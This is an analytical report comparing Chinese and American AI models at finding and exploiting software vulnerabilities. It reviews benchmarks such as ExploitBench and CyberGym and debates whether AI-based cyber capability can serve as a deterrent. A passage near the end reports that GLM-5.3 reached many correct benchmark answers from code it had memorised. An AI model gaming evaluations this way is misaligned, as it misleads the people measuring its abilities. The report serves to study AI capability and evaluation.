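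Whichever count is right, Mythos did worse than expected. It came 15th of 17 on recall among the setups that did not use Semgrep's harness. Opus 4.7, an older and much less feared model, had the same precision and a recall of 23.5 per cent. Opus 5 had the highest recall, at 38.2 per cent. Either Mythos is unremarkable at finding IDORs, or something about the test lowered its score.

The setup probably held Mythos back somewhat. The researchers gave the other models a prompt that explained IDORs and asked them to find only those, while Claude Security looks for many types of flaw at once. According to Semgrep, Mythos excelled at this broader search and found many critical and high-risk vulnerabilities, but its recall figure covers only IDORs.

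The researchers also scored the models differently, using an AI judge to assess the meaning of Mythos's reports but fixed matching rules for the other models. Such a judge may well be more lenient, which would have helped Mythos. Semgrep says the choice of matching rule changed its numbers enough that it is rerunning the tests.

The F1 scores also vary considerably between posts. The table includes the August 14 results from Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026).

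| Model | June 22 | July 22 | August 14 | August 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | 34.5% | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | 23.8% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 34.0% | 36.9% | 36.9% or 34.0%, depending on the hosting service |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% (grouped with Opus 4.7) | 34.3% | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 65.6% | 51.0% |
| Mythos | – | – | – | 23.7% |

GLM-5.2's score fell by 12 points between June and August, about four times the gap between it and Mythos. Opus 5's fell by almost 15 points in eleven days. Semgrep said on August 14 that IDOR detection is noisy from run to run, and that it did not yet know whether GLM-5.3 was really worse than its predecessor. With this much noise, the August results don't establish that GLM-5.2 is better than Mythos, even at finding IDORs, but they make it unlikely that Mythos, as customers could then use it, was far better at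 this one task.

GLM-5.2 has a clearer advantage on cost, though mostly over models other than Mythos, for which Semgrep had no cost figure. One run of Opus 5 cost $22.23, slightly more than five runs of GLM-5.2. If five runs again increased GLM-5.2's coverage by a little over half, it would find about 25 per cent of the flaws, still well short of what Opus 5 found in one run.

Semgrep also has a commercial interest in these results. Two days after the August comparison, Semgrep (2026) published another comparing its own product, Semgrep Multimodal, with Mythos. The product had a recall of 59.9 per cent, against 13.9 per cent for Mythos, and found 63 IDORs that Mythos had missed. The post ends by inviting readers to try the product on their own code. A company that sells a harness benefits when famous models look weak without one, and when a cheap model looks good enough to use inside it.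 But Semgrep also published results that do not help its sales. Only 57.5 per cent of its product's reports were correct, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos, and in the July audit the product found just two of the 19 flaws that every model had missed.

### The effect of the harness

Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's harness, so it could not separate the model's ability from the harness's contribution. This is a serious problem because the harness can matter more than the model. When the researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses, its best recall was 6.5 times its worst, and in one of the three it did worse than Mythos.

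In the July results, a good harness helped Sol find more flaws, but a larger share of its reports were wrong. With only the standard prompt, Sol found 25 per cent of the flaws, and 88 per cent of its reports were correct. In Semgrep's harness it found 73 per cent, but only 53 per cent of its reports were correct, and someone has to read and dismiss the rest.

Kimi K3 gained much less from the same harness, with its recall rising only from 22.6 to 30.1 per cent. The gap in F1 between the two models grew from 5 points to 22. This counts against Zhou Hongyi's argument that a good harness lets a weaker model catch up, since the stronger model benefited more. But the comparison covers only one harness and one pair of models, and Semgrep's published tables do not show how GLM-5.2 would perform with that harness.

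Other tests give the idea more support. Tencent (2026) ran GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, in its own security system, Xuanwu Atuin AI. The system solved 84.0 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws on which Tulongfeng later scored 99.4 per cent. Z.ai had reported 68.7 per cent for the same model inside Claude Code. Z.ai later reported 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

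So a Chinese model older than GLM-5.2, in a good harness, matched the CyberGym score that Z.ai reported for Mythos 5. But CyberGym doesn't test whether a model can find unknown flaws. Tencent may also have had some doubts about its first setup. Its *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the experiment with GLM-5.2, it blocked all network connections except those to a short list of approved services. The flaws in CyberGym are public, so an agent with free internet access might look up the answers.

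The consultancy Booz Allen saw an even larger effect in a test of attacks on computer networks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models on its own, scoring 67 points below Mythos, but rivalled Mythos when it was given an attack harness. Booz Allen has not tested Chinese or open-weight models with a harness, but thinks fully capable combinations of the two probably already exist.

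These results make the Journal's detail about "additional prompting" believable, but they don't establish whether GLM-5.2 matches Mythos, because none of the tests ran both models in the same harness.

### How far ahead Mythos was at finding flaws

The larger Mythos's lead was, the more impressive it would be to match it. Epoch AI's June review treats finding flaws and exploiting them separately. The group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the lead could be 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

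According to Epoch AI, sceptics thought GPT-5.5 was just as good as Mythos Preview partly because of scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Epoch AI also pointed to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, leaving little room for a difference.

Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still left the best models room to improve, so it looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 notable organisations had recorded. In April, when Mythos Preview came out, the number was 142 per cent above the 2025 level, and in May it was 262 per cent above it. Spending had also risen sharply, so the increase doesn't necessarily show a huge leap in ability. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and companies that suddenly search much harder will find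 more flaws with any capable model.

Epoch AI also cites the startup AISLE, which says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Mowshowitz's objection is stronger here, because recognising a flaw in a passage that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding the passage in a large program.

Mythos Preview found only one minor bug in curl. This result is harder to dismiss, because curl's developers had reportedly used several AI scanners already. The lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Curl may also have few flaws left, since it is one of the most carefully checked programs in the world.

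Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. It attributed the lower number of false alarms partly to the model's skill with exploits, because a model that can build a working attack can check that a flaw is real. In Semgrep's August test, however, GLM-5.2's reports were correct slightly more often than Mythos's. That test covered only missing permission checks, and most of the flaws that made Mythos famous were of other kinds.

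If Epoch AI is right, GLM-5.2 could come close to Mythos at finding flaws and still lack the ability that made Anthropic hold Mythos back. Dennison, whose company has access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, thinks this is the case. "Detection was never the party trick," he told SC Media. In his view, Mythos's real strength was repeatedly turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit, and no open-weight model was close to that.

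## The case that GLM-5.2 was well behind Mythos

Z.ai published no cybersecurity scores when it released GLM-5.2, so the early evidence on how well it exploits flaws comes from outside testers. One of them, the US government's testing body CAISI, compared it directly with Mythos Preview in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 8, 2026). GLM-5.2 scored far lower on both of the main cyber tests.

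### CAISI's two tests

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the fix and a version of V8 without it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test has 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to making V8 run code of the attacker's choice. CAISI reports the percentage of milestones each model reached across all the flaws.

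CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult security puzzles from a platform Arizona State University developed. In these "capture the flag" challenges, the player typically has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
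| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

The standard errors are about one percentage point on ExploitBench and three on CTF-Archive. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview on the puzzles could therefore be due to chance, but GLM-5.2's deficit is much too large to explain that way.

Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2's cyber ability close to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier, in February. That four-month gap matters because Mythos Preview appeared during it and far outdid Opus 4.6 at building exploits in Anthropic's Firefox test.

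### Where the weaker models stop

Lee and Brumley (2026) say in *ExploitBench* that they designed their test because earlier ones counted a crash as a successful exploit. A crash proves that the flaw is real, but an attacker usually wants control of the machine. In the hotel example, a crash is like making the lock's display go dark, which shows that something is wrong with the lock but doesn't open the door.

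GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, was tested in May. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 38 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 13 |
| Gained some control inside V8's protective barrier | 35 | 13 | 12 | 3 |
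| Got past the barrier | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four models could reach the faulty code, which mostly requires reading the fix. Only Mythos Preview regularly got past the barrier. But GLM-5.1 was already far behind by the second row, so it was weak at earlier steps as well as the last and hardest ones.

The harness mattered much less here than in the tests of finding flaws. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding tool, it completed one full exploit instead of none. Reminders during the task helped some models with the middle stages but reduced Mythos Preview's full exploits from 18 to 16.

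Money might make more difference. An attempt with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, compared with $6.49 for GLM-5.1, so a user could run the Chinese model about 30 times for the same price. Repeated runs might well trigger more of the flaws, but they would probably help less with the later stages, because the models that failed often got stuck long before using up their allotted turns.

CAISI's scoring is fairly lenient on weak models, because easy milestones count as much as hard ones. Five of the 16 milestones cover reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw. A model that did only this for all 41 flaws would build no component of a working attack but still score about 31 per cent, compared with GLM-5.2's 21.4 per cent.

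### Putting different tests on one scale

To say that GLM-5.2 is roughly as able as Opus 4.6, CAISI needs a way to combine results from tests of very different difficulty. It uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. Each model has an unknown ability and each task an unknown difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the first minus the second. On the scale that CAISI uses in its charts, this works out as:

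probability of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the model has a 50 per cent chance of success, or odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points more able has odds of 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent. Another 400 points would raise the odds to 100 to 1, or about 99 per cent. The first 400-point gain adds 41 percentage points and the second adds 8, which is why raw percentages can mislead.

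A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. For cyber ability, CAISI also included results from two older tests, Cybench and CVE-Bench.

The published scores give a rough idea of the gap between the two models. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, so Mythos Preview's odds of success were about five times as high. On the puzzles, they were about three times as high. If every task in a test were equally hard, Mythos Preview would be about 280 points ahead on ExploitBench and 190 on the puzzles. The real gap is probably wider, because mixing easy and hard tasks pulls the scores of strong and weak models closer together.

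A drawback of the method is that it gives each model a single number for cyber ability. A model that was excellent at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them would get a mediocre number, and nobody could tell from it which skill the model lacked.

### How far to trust the result

CAISI tested the American models without their system-level safeguards, the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI place around a model to block dangerous requests. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it makes the American models look stronger than the versions most customers can use. Someone choosing between GLM-5.2 and the ordinary commercial version of Opus 4.8 for exploit work might find GLM-5.2 more useful, because it would answer requests that Opus 4.8's filters would block.

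Refusals don't explain GLM-5.2's low score. The model still had the refusal training that Z.ai built into it, but it never refused in a separate check on ten of the ExploitBench tasks.

The tester, CAISI, also belongs to a government that competes with China over AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, about CAISI's earlier report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, said the agency "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI's report described a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an index from the independent company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap.

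There are good reasons to think politics did not distort the GLM-5.2 result much. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and checked its setup by reproducing scores that Z.ai had published for two tests of science and mathematics. It also said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, which a hostile tester would be unlikely to say.

Other testers reached similar conclusions. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks covering skills such as vulnerability research and cryptography. On longer simulated attacks against a company network, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It thought its setup probably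 underestimated open models slightly, because it had not tried to get the best out of them.

Britain is a close ally of the United States, but the private testing company Irregular reached a similar conclusion. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) placed the model in the same range as Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found it less reliable. GLM-5.2 was about as sophisticated as these models on short technical tasks. It completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, on which the three American models did better. It often got through the first stage but failed to build on it.

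AISI saw a similar result on its network simulation, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining such a long task.

The more serious limit is that neither of CAISI's main tests measures whether a model can find unknown flaws in a large body of code. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw at the start. The puzzles require some searching, but in small programs deliberately written to contain a weakness.

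### Finding and exploiting side by side

CAISI and Semgrep can both be right because they tested different skills. Semgrep had models search whole codebases for missing permission checks and did not require them to attack anything. CAISI's browser test starts after the flaw has been found. It also requires detailed knowledge of how a browser engine handles memory, which is of little use in finding missing permission checks.

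Some of the clearest evidence for the distinction comes from Z.ai, which released a successor to GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, in August. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, includes scores for GLM-5.2 and several competitors. In the CyberGym test, a model has to trigger known flaws from a description.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
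| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 was less than 7 points behind Mythos 5 at triggering known flaws and almost 54 points behind at exploiting them. A journalist who saw only the triggering scores could reasonably have written that China had nearly caught up.

The model card labels the last row "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", while DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the same figures to Mythos 5. The second label is probably more accurate. Fable 5 normally passes cyber requests to Opus 4.8, which scored only 38.1 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, so a score of 78.0 almost certainly comes from Mythos 5, the stronger underlying model.

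These figures also weaken the objection about a rival government. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is only three points higher than CAISI's. Z.ai may have copied it from a later test by the British and American institutes, which produced the same score, but it would have had little reason to publish a figure it thought unfair.

In Tencent's harness, GLM-5.2 solved 84.8 per cent of the CyberGym tasks, slightly more than Z.ai's figure for Mythos 5. But in these tasks the model is given a description of a flaw and has to trigger it, which is only part of finding one.

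Irregular came closer to testing the whole job with its FrontierCyber suite, in which models do open-ended vulnerability research on real targets without being told what is wrong. GLM-5.2 read the source code, built its own tools and investigated odd behaviour, but solved none of the challenges. This is a reason not to read too much into Semgrep's results, which concern one common type of flaw. It doesn't settle the comparison with Mythos, because Irregular gave no score for Mythos and a model may have to do more than spot a flaw to get credit.

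### Did Z.ai copy American models?

Researchers at Graphistry, the security company that had praised GLM-5.2, suggested that its strengths may come from distillation, which means training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Axios quotes them as saying that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and ...". Axios gave no evidence for this, and Z.ai did not respond to its request for comment.

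The White House had made a broader accusation in a memorandum of April 23, saying that unauthorised distillation does not reproduce the original's full performance but lets foreign companies release products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true. His example was the cyber ability of GLM-5.1. Critics said Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.1 from Opus 4.6, yet it beat Opus 4.6 on many public benchmarks, although he admitted that this alone was consistent with the memorandum.

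Distillation would plausibly produce the pattern in the scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* makes this argument about Kimi K3, whose developer, Moonshot, faces a similar accusation from the US science adviser Michael Kratsios. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking software, so Claude's answers would provide plenty of good programming but very little exploit work as training data. A model trained on them would be good at programming but poor at attacking software. GLM-5.2 also fits this description.

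But GLM-5.2 was also far behind on work that no filter would block. One of CAISI's software tests, PortBench, has models rewrite ordinary command-line tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than the one on ExploitBench. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of fixing bugs, the gap was only 14 points.

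CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot train for it. The difference between the two gaps could mean that GLM-5.2 imitates strong models on familiar problems and does worse on new ones, as would be expected if the memorandum is right. It could also mean that Z.ai prepared its model for popular tests without copying anybody, or that PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones. None of this proves Graphistry's suggestion.

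GLM-5.3 casts some doubt on the idea that Chinese developers depend on the outputs of American models for this skill. According to its model card, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from further training. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Its ExploitBench score was more than double GLM-5.2's. If that account is complete, Z.ai found a way to teach exploitation without using Claude's outputs, and GLM-5.2 scored low mostly because it lacked practice.

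### The gap since the summer

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, was the first Chinese model to overtake GLM-5.2 at exploitation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 32 per cent for Kimi K3 and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on any of the 41 flaws tested, and The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 didn't either. The strongest American models succeeded on an average of 20 flaws.

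The institutes also tested the models on the 32-step network attack. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

GLM-5.3 came closer, scoring 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with the 57.2 per cent that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough, because Z.ai tested its own model, ran it in Anthropic's Claude Code and combined the best results from three attempts. On ExploitGym, another test of building exploits, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 293 for the best American model in the table.

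Anthropic published a similar result in September. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, a Swedish report, says that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic has no obvious interest in exaggerating how quickly a competitor caught up with Mythos, though it does have an interest in warning about open-weight models. On this evidence, an open Chinese model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits about four months after Anthropic announced it.

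By then the best American models had also improved, so Z.ai had gained a lot on Mythos Preview but little on the leading models. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, NIST, the US agency that CAISI belongs to, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems in cybersecurity. CAISI had found about the same lag for GLM-5.2.

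The evidence on finding flaws has also grown, but it is harder to interpret. When it launched GLM-5.3, Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-risk. Axios reports that some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. These are more demanding targets than new AI tools. As with 360's total, it is unclear how many of the findings would be confirmed if someone checked them. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that when the researchers behind CyberGym looked for new flaws, they found 759 crashes, from which human review confirmed nine zero-days. Z.ai may have filtered its findings much more carefully before counting them.

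In November, the Israeli company A Security tested GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and five models from Google, OpenAI and xAI on web applications containing flaws it had planted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek's model found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent per run, and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The applications were new, so no model could have seen them in training. But A Security gave the models 100 leads to work through inside its own system, and it did not test Mythos or any other Claude model.

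Tests that use existing code can overstate a model's skill, because a model that remembers the original program can spot what has been changed. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this is more a reason to distrust such tests in general than a criticism of Z.ai.

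The gap is still widest on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model. In separate, different evaluations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, according to The Straits Times, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all twelve of its scenarios, according to Realtid. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, in December 2025. GLM-5.3 arrived eight months later, so a four-month estimate of the gap may be too short for attacks that spread from one compromised program to a whole network.

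## Whether the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds

Zhou Hongyi wanted a Chinese Mythos partly so that Chinese organisations could find and fix their own flaws. He also argued that two countries with such a tool would deter each other from using it. Sina's *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026) carries a text of his speech, and The Decoder translated the passage about nuclear war. His argument runs roughly as follows:

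1. AI makes serious flaws quick and cheap to find, for attackers as well as defenders.
2. American organisations have the best tool for this and Chinese ones may not use it, so China faces "one-way transparency".
3. There has never been a nuclear war because both sides had nuclear weapons and deterred each other.
4. The same is true in cybersecurity.
5. China therefore needs an ability equal to that of Mythos.

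China could have good reason to want such a tool even if the nuclear comparison fails. In 360's press text, which Caijing published, Zhou says that China should find and repair its own flaws first instead of waiting for others to find them. Strategists call it deterrence by denial when strong defences discourage an attacker, and deterrence by punishment when the fear of retaliation does. Repairing flaws is a form of denial, while the nuclear comparison is about punishment, which is much harder to apply to software.

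### Cheap flaws and one-way transparency

Zhou said that a good zero-day can sell for $1 million or even $10 million on the black market, while Mythos, according to estimates he did not identify, finds a valuable flaw for less than $1,000 of computing on average. The comparison somewhat exaggerates AI's cost advantage, because a black-market buyer also pays for rarity and secrecy, and the computing cost excludes the people who check the results. But even if the true cost were 20 times higher, it would still be less than $20,000.

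Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, wrote in mid-September that reports of vulnerabilities had reached record levels since June, but that nobody had yet observed a proportionate increase in cyberattacks.

Zhou has reason to worry that Americans might search Chinese systems for weaknesses. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, cites a Financial Times report from June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency deploy Mythos for offensive cyber operations. One person close to the matter said the model would be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether Anthropic's engineers were helping with any active operation.

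"One-way" is an exaggeration. China runs much of the same software as the rest of the world, so when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw that Mythos found, Chinese users can install the fix too. Although China was behind, its defenders also had their own tools, including GLM-5.2 and Tulongfeng.

The argument is stronger for software that only China uses. Project Glasswing has little reason to repair a Chinese operating system or database, so flaws there could stay open to anyone who finds them first. The first members of 360's own alliance come from roughly this part of the industry, including Kylin, which makes an operating system, and Dameng, which makes databases.

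Even a Chinese system fully equal to Claude Mythos would not stop Americans from looking for flaws in Chinese systems, just as nuclear weapons did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from spying on each other. China could look for flaws in American systems in return, which might be useful, but each country would then be able to see into the other's systems.

### What makes a threat work

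Deterrence by punishment works when a would-be attacker expects to lose more than it gains:

chance of being identified × chance of effective retaliation × damage from retaliation > gain from attacking

A nuclear power that is attacked has a high chance of identifying the attacker and of hitting back effectively, and the damage it threatens is enormous. If the victim of a cyberattack had a 60 per cent chance of identifying the attacker and then a 50 per cent chance of hitting back effectively, the attacker's expected loss would be only 30 per cent of the threatened damage. A very large threat might still deter the attacker, but a moderate one probably would not.

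Software flaws make effective retaliation less likely because the enemy can fix a flaw once it learns of it, whereas a missile still works after the enemy learns that it exists. In the hotel example, a guest who threatens to break into the manager's office has to give some proof that he can. If he explains that the locks open after a power cut, the manager will have them repaired, but if he explains nothing, the manager may not believe him.

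Zhou recognized part of this problem when he said that a country with such a tool can find unknown flaws in the world's software and critical infrastructure while its rivals do not know what it has found, or how much. This secrecy is a great advantage in a surprise attack, but a deterrent has to be visible to the country it is meant to deter. Uncertainty may make a government more careful, since it can't tell which of its own systems are at risk, but it may also tempt the government to strike first or to assume that the other side is bluffing.

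A flaw can remain useful to attackers after its fix is published. Zhou described a case in which a fix comes out in the morning, AI works out the flaw from it by noon, and attackers exploit the flaw that evening. Anyone who hasn't installed the fix by then is still vulnerable. This gives attackers a few hours or days, or longer against careless victims, but a government can't base a lasting threat on the hope that its rival will be slow to update.

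In *网络空间的攻防平衡与网络威慑的构建* (2018), Shen Yi and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University set out why sceptics think cyber deterrence fails in practice: a victim may not know whom to punish, governments have not made clear which acts they would punish, and it is hard to retaliate in proportion. Some pessimists add that attackers have the upper hand in cyberspace, which makes frequent cyber wars and escalation likely.

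Shen and Jiang argue that sceptics of cyber deterrence lump together incidents of very different severity, and that victims can often identify their attackers. They also point out that the consequences of a large cyberattack are very uncertain. In their view, the questions of whom to punish, when and how can mostly be answered, and great powers can make deterrence work in practice.

This argument seems most convincing for the largest attacks. Few states would have both the means and a motive to shut down a national power grid, and the victim would put great effort into finding out which one did it. The argument is much less convincing for spying and theft, which are common and rarely worth a war. So even if Shen and Jiang are right, deterrence would not protect China from most of what Zhou means by one-way transparency.

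AI may also have made attackers harder to identify since they wrote. Zhou listed the spread of attack skills to ordinary people as one of the main changes Mythos brought. He said an AI hacker with 60 or 70 per cent of an expert's skill is still dangerous, because anyone with one can copy it in enormous numbers. But nuclear deterrence depends on very few states having the weapons. If thousands of groups can carry out an advanced attack, its sophistication is no longer evidence that a government was behind it.

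Martin reports that Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group using Claude to search for vulnerabilities. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, according to Anthropic, and it found several zero-days in a major security product. Someone who knew only about the flaws might well have suspected an intelligence agency.

The damage from retaliation is the factor most likely to change in Zhou's favour. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that AI-enabled cyber operations can rival physical weapons. If they are right, states will have more to fear from retaliation, but also from accidents. Experts cited in a Croatian article, tportal's *Kako će izgledati i kada će doći do AI 'kibernetičkog nuklearnog rata'*, warn that a cyber conflict between AI systems could start, escalate and end before political leaders understood what was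 happening. An automated defence might mistake an ordinary technical fault for an attack by another state.

### Finding flaws faster than others repair them

Zhou has a good reply to the objection that flaws don't stay usable. He said that the most dangerous thing is now the ability to keep finding flaws, rather than any particular one. If a rival repairs one, the tool finds another. On this view, the tool should be compared to a nuclear arsenal, and each flaw to a single round of ammunition.

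How good the reply is depends on two rates. Over the long run, the number of usable flaws a country holds is roughly:

flaws found per year × average years before someone fixes them

A country that finds 50 usable flaws a year, each of which lasts two years, will have about 100 at any time. If AI lets it find 500 a year, it will have about 1,000, and losing one will hardly matter. But if defenders also use AI and cut the average life of a flaw to about five weeks, or a tenth of a year, the country will have only about 50, half as many as before AI.

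Zhou expects the supply of flaws to last. In the speech, he estimated that human programmers leave four to six flaws in every thousand lines of code, and that AI, which writes code dozens of times faster, produces proportionally more flaws. His estimate probably includes many ordinary errors that an attacker couldn't use. The supply also varies a lot between programs, as Mythos Preview's very different results on curl and Firefox suggest.

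The reply also gives a country a way to prove that it can find flaws without losing that ability. Once a company has reported a flaw to Microsoft and Microsoft has confirmed it, the flaw is no longer much of a threat, but the company has publicly shown that it can find such flaws. A long public record of difficult discoveries would be fairly convincing evidence. 360 had made a start on such a record in June, with a few confirmed flaws in important products and many more that outsiders could not check.

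But retaliation takes more than finding flaws. An attacker has to turn them into exploits, get into the right networks and often stay there undetected for a long time. GLM-5.2 was weakest on these later steps, and 360 had given no figures for Tulongfeng's performance on them. In June, Zhou had a stronger case that China had a useful defensive tool than that it had a deterrent.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence partly holds. Each flaw becomes useless once repaired, but an attacker who can keep finding flaws can replace it, at least while attackers find flaws faster than defenders repair them. This ability does not help a victim identify an attacker, however, and it may matter less as more countries and groups acquire it.

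### Why equality may not be necessary

Nuclear history also gives little support to Zhou's inference from having a deterrent to having an equal one. In HK01's *清華研究員：中日直接衝突的可能性不高*, Zhou Bo, a researcher at Tsinghua University, says that the Cold War's balance of terror rested on nearly equal numbers of warheads. He says China and the United States have no such parity, putting the American total at more than 5,000 and the Chinese total at about 600.

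Yet few people doubt that China's nuclear weapons deter attacks. A country needs enough weapons that those surviving an attack could do unacceptable damage in return, and 600 may be plenty for that. If cybersecurity works the same way, China could deter attacks with a tool less capable than Mythos. This weakens Zhou's conclusion but makes his position easier to defend, because the gap between Chinese and American models might then matter little for deterrence.

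A government can also answer a cyberattack with sanctions or military force. China had these options before Mythos existed, and they probably deter a catastrophic attack more than any tool for finding flaws does.

Some other versions of the idea don't require the two sides to be equal. tportal describes "mutually assured collapse", the theory that a devastating cyberattack would also hurt the attacker. The harm to the attacker would depend on how closely the two countries' economies and networks are connected, so even a country with no cyber weapons would have some protection.

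In the United States, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a system of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate AI. They explicitly modelled it on nuclear deterrence, more than a year before Zhou's speech. Under this system, a state would need to be able to disrupt the leading AI projects, which is a different and possibly easier task than building an equally good AI.

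### A signal, a forecast or a sales pitch

James Griffiths, a former employee of the British intelligence agency GCHQ who now runs a cybersecurity consultancy, told The Independent that the announcement was a power play that borrows the idea of nuclear deterrence, Kıbrıs Manşet reported. He took it as a message to Washington that if America used such tools against China, China would use them against America. According to tportal, he also said that nobody could yet confirm what the new systems could do.

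If Griffiths is right, there is more reason to doubt 360's figures. A threat works as long as the other side believes it, so someone who wants to deter an enemy has a motive to exaggerate. But Zhou spoke in Chinese at an industry conference in Beijing, and much of his speech was about what Chinese security companies should do next. Washington was probably not his main audience, even if he expected people there to read the speech.

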